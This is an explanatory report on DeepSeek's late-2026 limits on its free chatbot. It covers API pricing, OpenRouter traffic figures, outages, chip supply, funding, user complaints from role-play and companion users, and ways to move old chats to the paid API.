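The limit on uploaded files is more effective, since the model never receives the rest of the document. At 1,000 tokens per page, the 430-page prospectus that Zhidongxi uploaded would be about 430,000 tokens. Reading it all would cost about 6.5 cents off-peak, compared with 0.15 cents for the 10,000 tokens that DeepSeek allowed. The limit also makes the context much smaller for every later question about the file.

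The daily quota limits how much the chatbot writes, which the other rules have little effect on. Output tokens are the most expensive, at four times the price of a cache miss and 200 times the price of a cache hit. A person who sends a hundred ordinary messages a day in the 120,000-token conversation uses about 7 cents' worth of the service, nearly four times the cost of reviving that conversation once. For this user, a quota that halved the number of messages would save more than a rule that prevented one revival a day.

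The API's prices also bear on how DeepSeek might count usage towards the quota. Twenty exchanges, each with 100 tokens from the user and 400 from the chatbot, involve about twelve times as many tokens in a conversation already 60,000 tokens long as in a new one. If the cache is intact, they cost only about 1.7 times as much, because nearly all the extra tokens are billed at the lower price for cache hits. A quota that counted every token equally would therefore penalise long conversations far more than their cost justifies. Counting messages would reflect the cost more closely for users who stayed active.

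Neither kind of quota would shift traffic away from the busiest hours, because a free user can use up the whole day's allowance at ten in the morning.

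## Rising demand and the shortage of computing capacity

DeepSeek blamed the limits on a lack of computing capacity, but it published no figures for how much it had or needed. Journalists measured demand mostly through OpenRouter, a service that passes API requests to models from many companies and publishes weekly token counts. Those counts rose steeply between August and November 2026, although by less than the headlines suggest.

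### DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter

The coverage repeatedly cites four weekly token counts. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026) reported that V4 Flash processed 7.22 trillion tokens from 27 July to 2 August. V4.1 Flash reached 15.8 trillion in the week of 14 September, according to *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑* (宋, 2026). The count for 19 to 25 October was 33.6 trillion, up 801% in a week. Yicai reported 59.2 trillion for 9 to 15 November, the week that ended as the limits appeared. In sequence, these figures look like an eightfold rise in three and a half months.

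However, OpenRouter counts each version of a model separately, and the four figures cover three versions. The August figure is for V4 Flash, released in April. V4.1 Flash appeared on 10 September. DeepSeek updated it on 17 October, and OpenRouter listed the update as a new entry, V4.1 Flash 1017. The two latest figures are for that entry. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) confirms this for the October figure. China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026) omits the "1017" and compares the October figure directly with the August figure for V4 Flash.

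The 801% rise is mostly due to the release date. Version 1017 came out on Saturday 17 October, so the previous week's total, which the percentage implies was about 3.7 trillion tokens, covered only two days. Daily traffic grew 2.6-fold, from about 1.9 trillion tokens to 4.8 trillion, and much of the increase came from developers switching from the September version. The 219% rise that 宋 reported for V4.1 Flash in September is inflated for the same reason, because the week before included only four days after the launch. Over the same period, traffic for the previous model, V4 Flash 0731, fell by 18% to 9.44 trillion tokens, and the two models' combined traffic grew by about 53%.

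DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* called this movement "version migration" and added the V4.1 versions together. In the week to 1 November, version 1017 grew by 43%, but the two versions combined grew by 22%. The table gives the combined growth for the other weeks with enough data.

| Week in 2026 | Leading version (trillion tokens) | Next Flash version (trillion tokens) | Together | Share of OpenRouter's total |
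|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–20 September | V4.1 Flash, 15.8 | V4 Flash 0731, 9.4 | 25.2 | 20% |
| 19–25 October | V4.1 Flash 1017, 33.6 | V4.1 Flash, 18.0 | 51.6 | 27% |
| 26 October–1 November | V4.1 Flash 1017, 48.1 | V4.1 Flash, 14.9 | 63.0 | 32% |
| 9–15 November | V4.1 Flash 1017, 59.2 | V4.1 Flash, 15.6 | 74.8 | 39% |
| 16–22 November | V4.1 Flash 1017, 65.0 | V4.1 Flash, 15.4 | 80.4 | 38% |
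| 23–29 November | V4.1 Flash 1017, 100.0 | V4.1 Flash, 13.5 | 113.5 | 45% |

The figures for 16 to 22 November come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and the 15.6 trillion for the week before is calculated from the 1% fall it reported. It also reported a 16% rise for version 1017, which implies 56 trillion for the week before, slightly below Yicai's figure of 59.2 trillion, possibly because OpenRouter revised its count. The last row comes from 金融界's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017周调用量100万亿Token，连续六周居首* (2026), a market brief that an AI system wrote from OpenRouter's data.

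On this basis, traffic to the two leading versions tripled between mid-September and mid-November. 界面新闻's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一* reported that three DeepSeek models were in OpenRouter's top ten on 5 August, with 13.3 trillion tokens between them. In the week to 1 November, the four DeepSeek models in DoNews' top 20 had 69.6 trillion, a fivefold rise in three months.

Some of the growth in demand came from longer answers. 宋 reported that in tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, V4.1 Flash wrote about 89,000 tokens per task, compared with about 62,000 for V4 Flash 0731. DeepSeek had cut the yuan price of output by 11%, but at these lengths the output for one task cost a customer about 28% more. Generating the extra tokens also takes more computing capacity.

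### From token counts to load on DeepSeek's servers

OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it, which excludes DeepSeek's direct API customers, cloud companies' own services and the free chatbot, as Yicai Global noted about the October figures. The omissions are large. OpenCode, a coding tool, reported processing 8 trillion tokens with V4 Flash on 1 August alone, according to 界面新闻, more than OpenRouter recorded for the model in the whole week. Five trillion of OpenCode's tokens came from a free trial.

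OpenRouter's figures can also overstate the load on DeepSeek's own servers, because OpenRouter can send a request for a DeepSeek model to another company that runs a copy. The traffic still going to the September version of V4.1 Flash may be an example. DoNews reported that the October update used the same API entry point, so developers did not have to change their code. If DeepSeek replaced the September version there, other companies were probably handling much of the 15 trillion tokens a week that the September version still received.

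The amount of computing needed per token also varies. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, 59.2 trillion input tokens would cost about $178,000 if every one hit the cache and $8.9 million if every one missed. Agents repeatedly reread the same context, so a high share of their input tokens probably hit the cache. Tripling the number of tokens could therefore require much less than three times the computing.

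59.2 trillion tokens a week is about 8.5 trillion a day. DeepSeek's website, app and API together handled 0.78 trillion on the day in February 2025 for which the company published figures. Even if only a fifth of the November traffic on OpenRouter reached DeepSeek, it would be about twice the company's total for that day.

No comparable count exists for the free chatbot. Its app was losing users in China in the middle of the year but remained popular elsewhere. In October, the investment firm a16z ranked DeepSeek fifth among AI websites worldwide and fourteenth among AI apps, according to *DeepSeek修好了，此前崩了近5小时* (刘, 2026). The users who stayed may also have sent more or longer messages.

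### Agents as the source of demand

The Herald attributed the growth in demand to office agents. An agent divides a task into steps, calls a tool such as a web search, adds the result to its context and rereads that context before choosing the next step. Because the agent repeats this loop, one instruction from a user can lead to dozens of requests to the model.

The newspaper's example is WorkBuddy, an office agent that Tencent launched in March 2026. QuestMobile counted 32.4 million monthly users in September, up 647% in a quarter, and 836 million uses, up 858%, or about 26 uses per person that month. Tencent counted 9 billion task requests between the launch and the end of October and said token use had grown 50-fold. Monthly use was much lower before September, so QuestMobile's count of uses and Tencent's count of requests are consistent only if a single use often includes several requests.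 Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told a conference in late October that WorkBuddy's tasks usually took a long time and used far more tokens than Yuanbao, the company's chatbot.

The Herald also cited a 2025 finding by Anthropic that a typical agent task uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a system of several agents uses about 15 times as many. If a tenth of the chats on a service became agent tasks, total token use would rise by 30% at the lower multiple and 140% at the higher one. Anthropic measured its own systems, so the multiples may differ for DeepSeek's models.

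Agents already dominate OpenRouter, with 80% of its tokens according to the Herald. Their share is lower in Yicai Global's breakdown by spending, which gives 31% to agent workflows and 27% to code, because agents use many cheap tokens and the coding tools counted separately often work as agents too. Hermes Agent, Claude Code and Codex, the three leading applications in DoNews' ranking at the start of November, are all agents.

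The connection between WorkBuddy and DeepSeek's own servers is less certain. WorkBuddy can use copies of DeepSeek's models run by cloud companies, and users can also enter their own settings, which may connect it to DeepSeek's API. The Herald did not report what share of WorkBuddy's tasks used DeepSeek's models. It argued that when a cloud company's copies reach capacity, the company usually sends the extra requests to DeepSeek's official API. It named no cloud company that does this and quoted nobody who had seen it happen.

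Its evidence was that WorkBuddy and Yuanbao also failed during several of DeepSeek's outages this year. Overflow would explain some failures, but most requests should have gone through if only the overflow depended on DeepSeek. Users who had connected WorkBuddy directly to DeepSeek's API would have lost service anyway. A fault at a cloud provider that both companies used would have had the same effect. The overflow theory is plausible but remains one newspaper's inference.

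### The outages of October and November

On 15 October 2026, DeepSeek's website, app and API began to fail at 8:11. By 9:06 the company had reported on its status page that it knew the cause. It had a fix in place at 12:49, and service returned at 13:04. The Herald called this the longest general outage since DeepSeek's founding. WorkBuddy, Yuanbao and OpenRouter also lost access to DeepSeek's models.

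DeepSeek apologised that afternoon and refunded API customers, as credit, everything they had spent from 8 to 14 October. *宕机近5小时，DeepSeek发放补偿，有人领到上千元* (刘, 2026) reports that some received more than a thousand yuan. *服务中断近5小时，DeepSeek今日致歉* (杨, 2026) reproduces the full apology, which does not mention computing capacity. DeepSeek promised to find and remove "single-point dependencies", meaning parts whose failure can stop the rest of the system. That sounds more like a design weakness than a shortage of chips.

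Outsiders disagreed about the cause of the outage. A person at another model company told 中新经纬 (*崩了5个小时才修好，DeepSeek怎么了？*, 2026) that a cloud partner's scheduling system had probably failed, since DeepSeek should have been able to fix its own bug quickly. Others suggested overload or a configuration error. One technician also cited an answer DeepSeek's chatbot had given a user, which said its servers could not cope with so many people. That answer is not useful evidence, because a language model cannot observe the machines it runs on.

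In *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (2026), The Paper interviewed two people who put more weight on capacity. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, pointed out that DeepSeek had allowed each account only 20 simultaneous requests while testing V4.1 Flash and had introduced peak pricing to make the service more stable. Tian took both as signs of little spare capacity. An executive at a cloud company agreed that computing capacity was extremely tight but also blamed DeepSeek's operations, because a company short of machines can refuse some requests and keep the rest of the service running.

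The executive's argument is the stronger one for this outage. The trouble began before DeepSeek's peak pricing starts at nine o'clock, so load is not an obvious trigger. A shortage of capacity could still have slowed the repair. As Tian explained, a restarted server has to reload the model's weights and take on traffic gradually. If the outage has damaged the caches, the model must reprocess conversations it would normally read from storage. Users who keep pressing "retry" add more requests. DeepSeek was trying to recover during the morning rush, when it had the least spare capacity.

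The outage of 7 November was much shorter. Zhidongxi reported a partial interruption of 45 minutes, although the Herald called the outage large-scale and general. Website users saw a message that the server was busy, according to Sputnik's *DeepSeek因算力不足限额使用* (2026). An interruption on 3 November had lasted about an hour and 50 minutes. On 15 November, the day users began to report the new limits, the chat service slowed for about 22 minutes.

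### Counting the incidents

Reports published within two weeks of each other gave totals of 5, 8, 10 and 57 incidents, all based on DeepSeek's status page. The totals differ mostly because the outlets covered different periods and counted different things.

| Count | Outlet | Period | Incidents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | Yicai | 1 October to about 16 November | Partial interruptions and service errors |
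| 8 | 中国新闻周刊 | 1 October to 3 November | All incidents |
| 10 | Zhidongxi | 1 October to 16 November | All incidents, of which 8 affected the chat |
| 57 | The Herald | 1 January to mid-November | Outages and slowdowns of every size |

The counts of eight and ten incidents are consistent, because Zhidongxi's ten are the eight listed by 中国新闻周刊 plus those of 7 and 15 November. The eight were on 2, 8, 15, 20 and 27 October and 3 November, with two more on 12 October. Zhidongxi also gives a separate count of eight, for incidents that affected the chat. Yicai wrote "at least" five and probably left out slowdowns, such as the one on 8 October, which lasted about three minutes.

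The Herald's count of 57 incidents is harder to check. *DeepSeek崩了3小时仍未修复，年内已发生多次故障* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek recorded six incidents in September. Subtracting those, seven in October and three in the first half of November leaves 41 for January to August, or about five a month. Pingoru's *DeepSeek Outage History*, a log built from the same status page, lists only three in April and three in May, after which the tracking seems to have stopped. IsDown, another tracking service, lists 26 in twelve months in its own *DeepSeek Outage History*. The Herald may have included small incidents that the trackers left out, or counted an incident once for each service it affected.

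Counts of serious failures also vary. On 15 October, 刘 put the year's total at no fewer than ten, while 赵 gave at least 18 in *Deepseek服务器宕机，中断3小时仍未恢复*, citing only "statistics". Neither defined a serious failure.

The rate of incidents was nearly constant, with six in September, seven in October and three in half of November, although Zhidongxi wrote that they had become steadily more frequent since October. The trackers' figures imply that the rate had roughly doubled since the first half of the year, while the Herald's total implies that it had hardly risen. The Herald's account that failures became more severe is better supported. It described those in the first half as mostly slow replies and occasional failed requests, whereas in the autumn there were interruptions lasting hours.

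Availability figures are more useful for judging how severe the outages were. From August to October, the V4.1 Flash API was available 99.46% of the time and the V4 Pro API 99.74%. 中国新闻周刊 projected the first figure to 47.3 hours of downtime a year, which is equivalent to about 12 hours over the three months. The outages of 15 September, 2 October and 15 October lasted roughly ten hours in total. V4.1 Flash launched in September, so the August part of its figure presumably covers the previous model.

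Three long failures in three months are a reliability problem, and DeepSeek's own engineering may have caused some of them. They are therefore weaker evidence of a shortage than the peak prices, which DeepSeek introduced to spread the load.

### Chips and the planned data centre

DeepSeek had trouble buying or renting enough machines to meet the sudden rise in demand. The United States bans the sale of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was nonetheless using banned Nvidia chips to develop a model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed the sale, then dismantled and shipped them to China. Even if the report is right, smuggling is a poor way to get enough chips to serve more than a hundred million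 people.

The main legal alternative is Huawei, which has limited output and other large customers. Digital Today, citing The Information, reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before DeepSeek released V4, partly to sell that model through their own clouds. These companies could take over some of the demand for DeepSeek's models, but they were also competing with it for chips.

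DeepSeek plans a data centre of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarised that report and added that these chips would be only part of the site's eventual capacity. Even allowing for differences between chips, this would be a very large increase from the roughly 1,800 GPUs of February 2025.

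The Ulanqab site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, depending on how many chips Huawei can make, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. That is at least a year after DeepSeek ran short of capacity in November 2026. DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan.

### Money

DeepSeek could afford more computing capacity. In October, a few months after its first outside funding round, it raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The nearly 30 investors included Tencent and CATL, which had also invested in the first round. Yicai wrote that investors expected most of the new money to go into computing infrastructure. 中国新闻周刊 reported that DeepSeek was also preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and could file as early as the end of 2026.

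The second round closed only weeks before the limits, so DeepSeek had hardly had time to turn the money into working machines. 差评 argued more broadly that a Chinese AI company cannot simply buy capacity, however much cash it has. The argument holds for the most advanced chips but is weaker for rented capacity, since Chinese cloud companies were already running DeepSeek's models for their own customers. DeepSeek could in principle have paid one of them to run part of the free chatbot. There is no public information on whether it tried, or whether any of them had machines to spare.

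### A shortage or a choice of priorities

Yicai reported an industry view that DeepSeek had to divide limited computing capacity among training, the paid API and the free chatbot. On that view, DeepSeek faced a real shortage and chose which users it would affect. It remains unclear how much the limits on free users resulted from rising demand and how much from a decision to protect training and the paid API.

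There is good evidence that the shortage was real. DeepSeek had restricted developers as well as free users, through August's peak prices and a cap of 20 simultaneous requests during the September tests. A company with idle machines would have had little reason to do either. Liang Wenfeng had also complained to investors about computing capacity in July, before the autumn surge.

Liang's remarks also give reason to suspect that training came first. He told the investors that the team knew its direction and how to train its models, so the limit he described was on research. A founder with his long-term priorities might well restrict a free chatbot rather than delay a training run. But the published accounts of the meeting give no figures for how DeepSeek divided its chips between training and the chatbot, and none have appeared since. It is not even clear that the same machines do both. Tian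 Feng raised the possibility that tests of a new model share machines with the live service, but only as a hypothetical.

There is better evidence that DeepSeek prioritized paying customers over free users. It exempted the API from the November limits, and its September price cuts were likely to attract more API traffic. Traffic to the two V4.1 versions on OpenRouter rose by about half in the two weeks after the limits appeared. If DeepSeek served much of that increase itself, it was taking on more paid traffic while turning free users away. But other hosts may have handled the increase, and the lower prices partly reflect a design that needs less computing.

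The free chatbot was also expensive to serve. If it accounts for the direct costs outside the API in the first seven months of 2026, serving it cost more than twice as much as serving the API. The API's share must have grown since then, but cutting free use by a quarter could still have freed a useful amount of capacity.

The limits applied all day, which is a little odd if the shortage is worst during office hours. DeepSeek could have relaxed the quota in the evening, when its API prices are lower, but nobody reported that it did. Keeping the same limit all day is simpler, and users abroad keep the servers busy at other hours. DeepSeek may also have used the quieter hours for training, which can run through the night.

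差评 argued that limiting free users first was sensible because API customers had paid for a service that worked. The Herald went further, suggesting that leading open-model companies might gradually "abandon" free users. DeepSeek's chip plan is some evidence against that forecast. The company reportedly intends to use the 160,000 Huawei chips to answer requests and has no current plans to train models on them, so it expects to serve far more traffic than it does now. It is unknown how much of that capacity would go to free users.

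## How users reacted

The limits did the most harm to people who kept long projects in a single conversation or used the chatbot for role-play or companionship. Many of them complained on social media and in app stores in the days after 15 November. Other users defended DeepSeek, and by 17 November one-star and five-star reviews were appearing in Apple's Chinese app store at nearly the same rate.

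### People with work in a long conversation

差评 described novelists who had built up 400,000 to 500,000 characters of story and character notes in the app, stopped writing for a few days and came back to find their conversation closed. They could still export the text, but pasting it into a new conversation would take 10 to 13 messages at the new maximum length. If they uploaded it as a file, the chatbot would read only the first 3% or 4%.

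Other people had stored medical case data, reading material for postgraduate entrance exams or templates for business documents. Users can copy out a finished text such as a template in a minute, but decisions scattered through weeks of discussion are harder to recover. 凤凰网科技 gave the example of a user who has spent days revising an article with the chatbot, telling it which expressions to avoid and which paragraphs are final.

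Students complained that conversations had stopped working when they were halfway through revising a paper, according to *DeepSeek一夜间让大量用户失恋，背后是游戏行业的富贵？* (游戏葡萄, 2026), an article from a games-industry outlet. The article did not specify which limit they had reached. Under the daily quota, they would have had to wait up to a day, while under the rule on idle conversations they would have lost the whole discussion.

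差评 judged that people who asked about ten questions a day would hardly notice the limits. They were most likely to hit one by uploading a long document.

### Role-play and companion conversations

Users typically start a role-play by giving the chatbot a description of a character and a setting, or part of a novel. The chatbot then writes the character's lines, and the user replies. 游戏葡萄 reported that users traded advice on prompts and that some people sold ready-made characters and scenarios. One reviewer who gave the app one star called it "your game". The outlet compared the complaints to those of players who learn that a long-running online game is about to close.

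Role-players who moved between stories could lose some to the seven-day rule even if they used the app every evening. Suppose a user has five long stories, all recently opened, and picks one at random each evening. Each story has a 0.8⁷, or 21%, chance of going unused for seven evenings, so on average about one of the five closes in the first week. Under the 72-hour rule, the chance is 0.8³, or 51%, and on average two or three close within three days. Someone who plays the same story every evening doesn't lose it under either rule.

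People who treated the chatbot as a partner or friend usually kept everything, including small talk, quarrels and reconciliations, in one very long conversation. 差评 compared starting a new conversation to having a lover with amnesia, and quoted a user who said that being cheated on had upset them less. Zhidongxi found a user who described the interruption as something like heartbreak.

Pasting a character's original description into a new conversation does not bring the character back, because after several months its manner comes largely from earlier exchanges and the description may be only a small part of the context. 游戏葡萄 noted that the familiar tone and shared experiences were hard to recover even through the API. It also cited a user's finding that DeepSeek's website adds details to each turn, such as the date and the user's city, that a plain API request lacks. The outlet thought these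 hidden additions made the replies a little warmer.

These users were the most visible group but, as 游戏葡萄 itself acknowledged, they may not have been the largest. It attributed their visibility to strong feelings and collective posting. A student who lost an afternoon's work would have less reason to keep posting about it.

### Earlier losses of AI companions

Some Chinese users had already lost AI companions that summer. A central government policy banning AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July, and some users felt an "emotional void" afterwards, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the rule made ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdraw companion apps. One woman, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend,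 according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story.

A change in the model's style could also distress users who were still able to continue their conversation. *升级后的DeepSeek，让年轻人集体“失恋”* (纵向青年, 2026) describes Dudu, a woman in her twenties or early thirties who thought of DeepSeek's chatbot as her boyfriend. She especially liked the joking tone of the reasoning that the app displayed before each answer. After an update, she told the chatbot that she had a stiff neck and had to work on Saturday. The displayed reasoning was now a plan to give advice on the neck first and then respond to the earlier conversation. She found the change painful and compared it to a breakup.

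That article appeared on 9 September, the day before DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash, so it concerns an earlier update. Dudu still had her old conversation, but the replies no longer sounded the same. In November, users lost the conversation, but the model stayed available. People were evidently attached to both the chatbot's manner and their history with it.

All of this comes from individual accounts. They are good evidence that losing an AI companion can hurt badly, but they don't show how many users feel this way, how long the hurt lasts or whether it affects their health. Journalists also tend to choose people with strong reactions over those who simply opened a new chat.

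The July rule might have driven some users from companion apps to DeepSeek's general chatbot, although there is no direct evidence of this. Such a move would help explain why so many of the November complaints were about role-play. QuestMobile's count of DeepSeek's monthly users fell from about 130 million in June to 123 million in September, so any users who came from companion apps were outnumbered by those who left DeepSeek. Companion app users could also have switched to another companion product. 游戏葡萄 listed several on sale at the end of November, including ByteDance's Maoxiang (猫箱), which cost 25 yuan a month.

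### Reviews in the app stores

差评 counted 1,042 new one-star reviews and 1,136 new five-star reviews on Apple's Chinese app store in the first four days of the limits. In less than 12 hours on 17 November, there were 203 one-star and 196 five-star reviews. About one in ten complaints asked DeepSeek for a paid membership, or roughly a hundred reviews if the outlet counted one-star reviews as complaints.

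The count is too narrow to measure opinion among all users. It covers one store, which leaves out people who downloaded the app on an Android phone or used the website. The reviewers also chose to take part, and there was one new one-star review for about every 118,000 of September's 123 million monthly users. Most users probably did not write a review, whether they disliked the limits or approved of them.

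差评 did not publish its method or figures for an ordinary four-day period. A popular free app receives five-star reviews every day, and DeepSeek's outages had also given users reason to leave one-star reviews, so the limits clearly prompted some of the 2,178 reviews but may not have prompted all of them. 差评 saw reviewers arguing with each other, with a complaint about the quota followed directly by praise for Liang Wenfeng.

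正在新闻 (2026), in *DeepSeek限额后差评激增*, reported a surge of bad reviews across the main app stores on 17 November. DeepSeek scored 2.6 out of 5 in Xiaomi's store, where 6,360 of about 13,000 reviews were negative, and 3.8 in Apple's. These figures appear to cover the app's whole time in each store, including complaints from before the limits, and the outlet gave no earlier scores for comparison. Among the latest negative reviews in Xiaomi's store, it found several users who objected to the limits and others who welcomed them because they thought chatting should not take up computing resources.

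### Reactions outside China

Some members of DeepSeek's Reddit community tried to save their conversations. One user exported the history as a ZIP archive and asked ChatGPT to split it into smaller files, according to 凤凰网科技. The history was still too long for the new service to accept at once, so the user had to use other models to condense it section by section, then add the important parts to a new chat.

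This was slow and produced only a summary of the old conversation. A summary might be enough for a research project, but for companion users it would keep the events and lose most of the wording, which was what many of them missed. The outlet described only a few Reddit posts, which don't show how most users abroad felt.

Little is known about how Russian and Korean users reacted. The Russian technology site Лайфхакер (2026) reported the complaints on 16 November in *Пользователям DeepSeek начали урезать лимиты*, but it took them from IT之家 and quoted no Russian users. It added that the limits did not yet seem to apply to everyone.

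### The argument over role-play and free use

Zhidongxi found heated arguments in the comments on DeepSeek's official social media accounts. Many people called the limits unreasonable and asked for a way to pay, mostly to keep their old conversations. Others replied that DeepSeek's chatbot was never meant for role-play or companionship, or that charging users would not fix a shortage of machines.

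Some five-star reviewers were harsher, describing the people who left one-star reviews as "invalid users" who wasted computing capacity. One congratulated DeepSeek on finally cutting ties with them. Another welcomed the limits because the company could now concentrate on training towards artificial general intelligence. Liang has stated similar priorities, but DeepSeek has not said that it used the saved capacity for training.

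The charge that role-players waste computing power is partly a judgement about what deserves it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a love story deserves less than a term paper. The charge is weaker as a claim about cost. At API prices, processing one Chinese message of the new maximum length costs about as much as five ordinary turns in a 120,000-token role-play whose cache is intact. A student who pastes in long texts can therefore use more capacity than someone chatting with a fictional detective. Role-players become expensive to serve when they send a great many messages or return to old stories, but so do other users who send as many messages or return to old chats.

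The limits also did not single out role-play. Role-players often write short messages and would seldom reach the 40,000-character cap. That cap and the limit on uploaded files mainly affected people working with documents, whose use the "invalid users" camp presumably considered legitimate.

Some users also argued against the role-players that their text did little to improve DeepSeek's models, according to 游戏葡萄, which showed a document that was circulating online. It suggested that low training value might have been one reason for the limits. This explanation has little support, because DeepSeek has not given it and the document's origin is unclear.

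差评 itself defended DeepSeek, arguing that people had no right to demand more from a free service. Its article compared the company to a household that runs short of grain and serves its guests half a bowl less, and advised readers to accept the free service gracefully or pay for the API.

Other companies limit free use too, which is a good answer to anyone who thought DeepSeek owed them unlimited use. 霞光AI实验室 pointed out that Claude, Kimi and Perplexity all reserved higher allowances or additional features for subscribers. But users of those services could buy more within the same product, which supports the complaints about DeepSeek. Yicai found that many of DeepSeek's critics were willing to pay and objected that the app gave them no way to do so. It is unfair to accuse those people of wanting everything for free, whether or not a subscription would have worked.

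The defence also barely addresses how DeepSeek introduced the limits. Users had put months of work into conversations without any warning from the app that they might become unable to continue them. A company that stops offering something for free can still give users time to prepare.

### Calls for clearer rules

Yicai reported on 17 November that the lack of explanation had angered some affected users. It accepted that DeepSeek was in no hurry to make money from consumers, but argued that this did not excuse neglecting their experience and that a product of this size needed more transparent rules.

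The reply that the chatbot is free does not really answer this criticism, because DeepSeek could have published the length of a "long" conversation or the size of the quota without using any computing capacity. This information would also have helped users avoid waste. They could, for example, have saved their last 30 messages for the important part of a task, or asked for a summary the day before a conversation closed.

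DeepSeek might still have had practical reasons for saying little. If it was adjusting the limits daily as demand changed, any published figures would soon have been wrong. Precise rules are also easier to evade. A program could send one word to every old conversation on the sixth day, or stop just short of the quota on each of several accounts. These are reasons to keep some details vague, but they don't justify letting users find out about a deadline after it has passed.

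Advance notice would also have had a drawback, because users would have rushed to revive and summarise old conversations. Suppose the chatbot had written 2,000-token summaries of a million conversations, each 120,000 tokens long. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, this would come to about $19,000. Spread over a week's notice, it would have added roughly 17 billion input tokens a day, about 6% of the input tokens that missed DeepSeek's cache on one day in February 2025. The company could probably have handled that even while short of capacity.

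Without such notice, users had to act on news reports. 凤凰网科技 advised readers whose conversations still worked to immediately ask the chatbot for a summary of what they had discussed, which requirements they had settled and what remained.

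## The paid API and the lack of a subscription

Free users who ran into the limits could not pay DeepSeek to lift them, but they could buy credit for the API and talk to the same model through another program. This became much easier on 13 November, two days before the first complaints, when DeepSeek released the code of a chat program that could import conversations from the app.

### The release of 13 November

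When a user of the app asked about the day's news, the app's software searched the web, fetched pages and added their text to the context. API customers had to build much of this themselves, although DeepSeek had sold access to its search engine since 17 October. From 13 November they could turn on a setting to have DeepSeek's servers do it for them, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The model could now search, open links in a message, and read PDFs, Office files and images. DeepSeek also offered speech recognition, speech synthesis and text recognition as separate services.

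The company built a chat program called Chat Demo to show what these functions could do, and published its code. Anyone can open it as a web page and use it with their own API key. Running a similar service for the public is harder because, as DeepSeek reminds developers, they must review content, register the model and label AI output.

On the same day, DeepSeek released a preview version of Harness, its agent program for computers, with an experimental plugin that imports chats from the app. When DeepSeek closed old conversations two days later, its notices suggested exporting the history to another app. DeepSeek may well have added the plugin with these closures in mind, although it has not linked the two events.

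### Moving an old conversation

A user first exports their chat history from the data management page in the app's settings. The app produces a link that opens in a browser and downloads a ZIP file of all the user's conversations, including closed ones.

The user then buys API credit through WeChat Pay or Alipay and creates a key. The platform shows the key only once, but a user who loses it can delete it and create another. Anyone who obtains the key can spend the balance, as 爱范儿 warned.

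On a phone, the user opens Chat Demo in the browser and adds it to the home screen, where it looks much like the old app. After entering the key, the user imports the ZIP file through Chat Demo's data management page. Harness runs on a computer and lets users log in with their platform account instead of pasting in a key. It is built for tasks involving files and tools, so continuing a story or a chat there is more complicated.

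The API does not store the conversation. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* explains that the program has to resend the earlier messages with every request. An imported chat can therefore continue where it stopped, as long as the program sends all of it. The first message costs the most because the model has to process the whole history. For a novelist with 500,000 Chinese characters, or about 300,000 tokens, it costs 0.30 yuan off-peak and 0.60 yuan at peak times, both less than ten US cents.

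The app never kept a personal profile of its users, so they don't lose one by leaving it. When 爱范儿 asked DeepSeek's chatbot for its impression of a user who had held 171 conversations with it, the chatbot replied that it could see only the current one.

### Where this route fails

Chat Demo keeps conversations, attachments and the API key in the browser, and clearing the browser's data deletes them. A user's phone and computer also keep separate histories, whereas the free app stored everything on DeepSeek's servers and showed it on any device.

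Users can move an export file between devices, but importing it replaces every conversation and attachment already on the receiving device. Someone who chats on the phone in the morning and on the computer at night would have to move the file twice a day, and one import in the wrong direction would delete the newer messages. 爱范儿 suggested connecting an online database, and had an AI coding agent build a version that synchronises through the Chinese storage service Nutstore (坚果云). That version worked between browsers in the outlet's test, but it requires users to trust another website with their API key and private chats.

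Chat length is less of a problem with DeepSeek's API than with rival chatbots. DeepSeek gave its V4 models a context of a million tokens, enough for about 1.7 million Chinese characters, and designed V4.1 Flash for the same length, which few chats reach. The Reddit user who had to condense a chat history piece by piece was moving it to a different service.

Some tools avoid the API. DeepShare, a browser extension described by 凤凰网科技, searches an exported history on the user's machine and turns selected parts into a text file, which the user can attach to a new free chat. This works for a short discussion, but Zhidongxi found a file limit of 10,000 tokens, so the free chatbot would probably read only the beginning of a long one. Another program, deepseek-keeper, only displays old chats, which is enough for people who only want a record.

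### A month's bill

Customers pay by the token, so their monthly bill depends on how much they chat and when. At peak times V4.1 Flash costs 2 yuan per million tokens of new input, 0.04 yuan for cached input and 8 yuan for output, according to 高恒说's *DeepSeek给智能装上了电表* (2026), a column on the business site TMTPost (钛媒体). Off-peak prices are half that. A user in China who chats only in the evening never pays the peak rate, but an evening user in New York may, because Beijing's morning peak falls between 8 and 11 p.m. there in winter.

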